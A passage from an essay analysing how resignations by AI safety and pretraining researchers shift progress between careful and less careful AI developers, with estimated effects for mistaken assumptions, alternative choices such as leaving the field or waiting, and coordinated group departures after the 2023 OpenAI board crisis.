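The threat still brought Altman back and led most of the old board to leave, without anyone passing knowledge to a new employer. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to fire Altman, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer of jobs made the threat much more credible, according to California Insider. Researchers worried about safety could use the same kind of pressure for the opposite purpose, but they would need somewhere credible to go.

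### The errors that do the most damage

The worst mistake is to misjudge the new employer, which could easily happen with a start-up. If the alignment researcher's new company is in fact less careful, T rises from 0.27 to 2.82 and G rises from −2.73 to 2.82, so the less careful developers gain ground from a move that seemed to set them back.

The estimate also depends on whether the old employer counts as careful. Someone who thinks no frontier developer is careful would count the pretraining researcher's old employer among the less careful ones. T would then be 0.15 − 0.18 = −0.03, so the resignation would slow the less careful developers slightly.

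Another serious error is to assume that anyone who quits will join a rival. If p is 100 percent instead of 5 percent, the pretraining researcher's T rises from 0.13 to 2.98, making it about 23 times as high. People who warn about lost know-how often describe what happens after a researcher joins a careless company without considering how likely the researcher is to join one.

Ignoring the counterfactual hire also greatly exaggerates the effects, although it doesn't change their signs. Suppose the alignment researcher would bring her new employer 19 days a year and the next candidate would bring 16, a difference of 3. Using 19 instead of 3 raises T to 2.67 and makes G −16.33.

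Leaving out the old employer's loss is a less serious error. T for the alignment researcher rises from 0.27 to 0.45, and G for the pretraining researcher falls from 0.31 to 0.15. Neither estimate changes sign, but the omission hides the main reason the careful company loses ground.

### Choices that change the result

People who have decided to quit still have some control over these numbers. The table gives T and G for different choices.

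| Choice | Alignment researcher: T | Alignment researcher: G | Pretraining researcher: T | Pretraining researcher: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the plan in the original case | 0.27 | −2.73 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Leave the field for good | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Wait until their know-how gives no advantage | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Avoid capability work (u falls to 1 day) | −0.03 | −1.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
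| Join another, less careful developer | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.98 | 3.16 |

Leaving the field suits someone who wants all developers to slow down, because T is then negative in both cases. It suits the alignment researcher less if she wants a careful company to lead, since that company would lose 3 days of progress.

Waiting long enough before taking a new post has the same effect as leaving the field. A year was enough in the earlier example of the researcher who went travelling. A shorter wait would remove only part of the new employer's advantage. Waiting makes most sense for people who may join a less careful developer, and has the greatest downside when the next employer is careful. People also need savings to support themselves while they wait.

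Avoiding capability work helps only if the new job is substantially different. Based on the patent studies, a change of role might cut u from 3 days to 1.5, which would leave the alignment researcher's T still slightly positive, at about 0.05. To bring u down to 1 day, she would probably also have to avoid advising colleagues who train models, which is hard to promise because colleagues who sit nearby ask questions.

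#### Leaving as a group

Suppose 20 pretraining researchers leave the most careful company over safety, few enough that adding up their individual effects introduces little error. If each has a 5 percent chance of joining a less careful developer, T is 2.64 and G is 6.24. If they all agree beforehand not to join one, and keep the agreement, T falls to −0.36 and G to 3.24. Without an agreement, a single rival might also hire all 20 and get a working team.

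They would need to agree before they resign, because recruiters act quickly. Within three days of Altman's firing in 2023, the chief executive of Salesforce publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. GeekWire reports that Microsoft put the cost of hiring the whole staff at about $25 billion, or some $32 million per employee. No nonprofit could compete with that, so a group would have to work out how to support members who can't afford to go unpaid.

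Getting people to agree may be harder still. NDTV reports that Alex Turner had persuaded more than 250 Google employees to support a petition before he resigned. Promising to avoid certain employers is a much bigger commitment than supporting a petition, and some people may break that promise when they get an offer.

A group that only threatens to leave may have to follow through if the company doesn't give in. The threat from OpenAI's staff was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them all. If only less careful developers can afford to hire a whole team, a group that relies on their offers may end up having to work for them. The group could instead arrange funding for independent research, or its members could apply separately to more careful employers. Either plan would put less pressure on the company, but the group could carry out its threat without helping the developers it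 worries about most.
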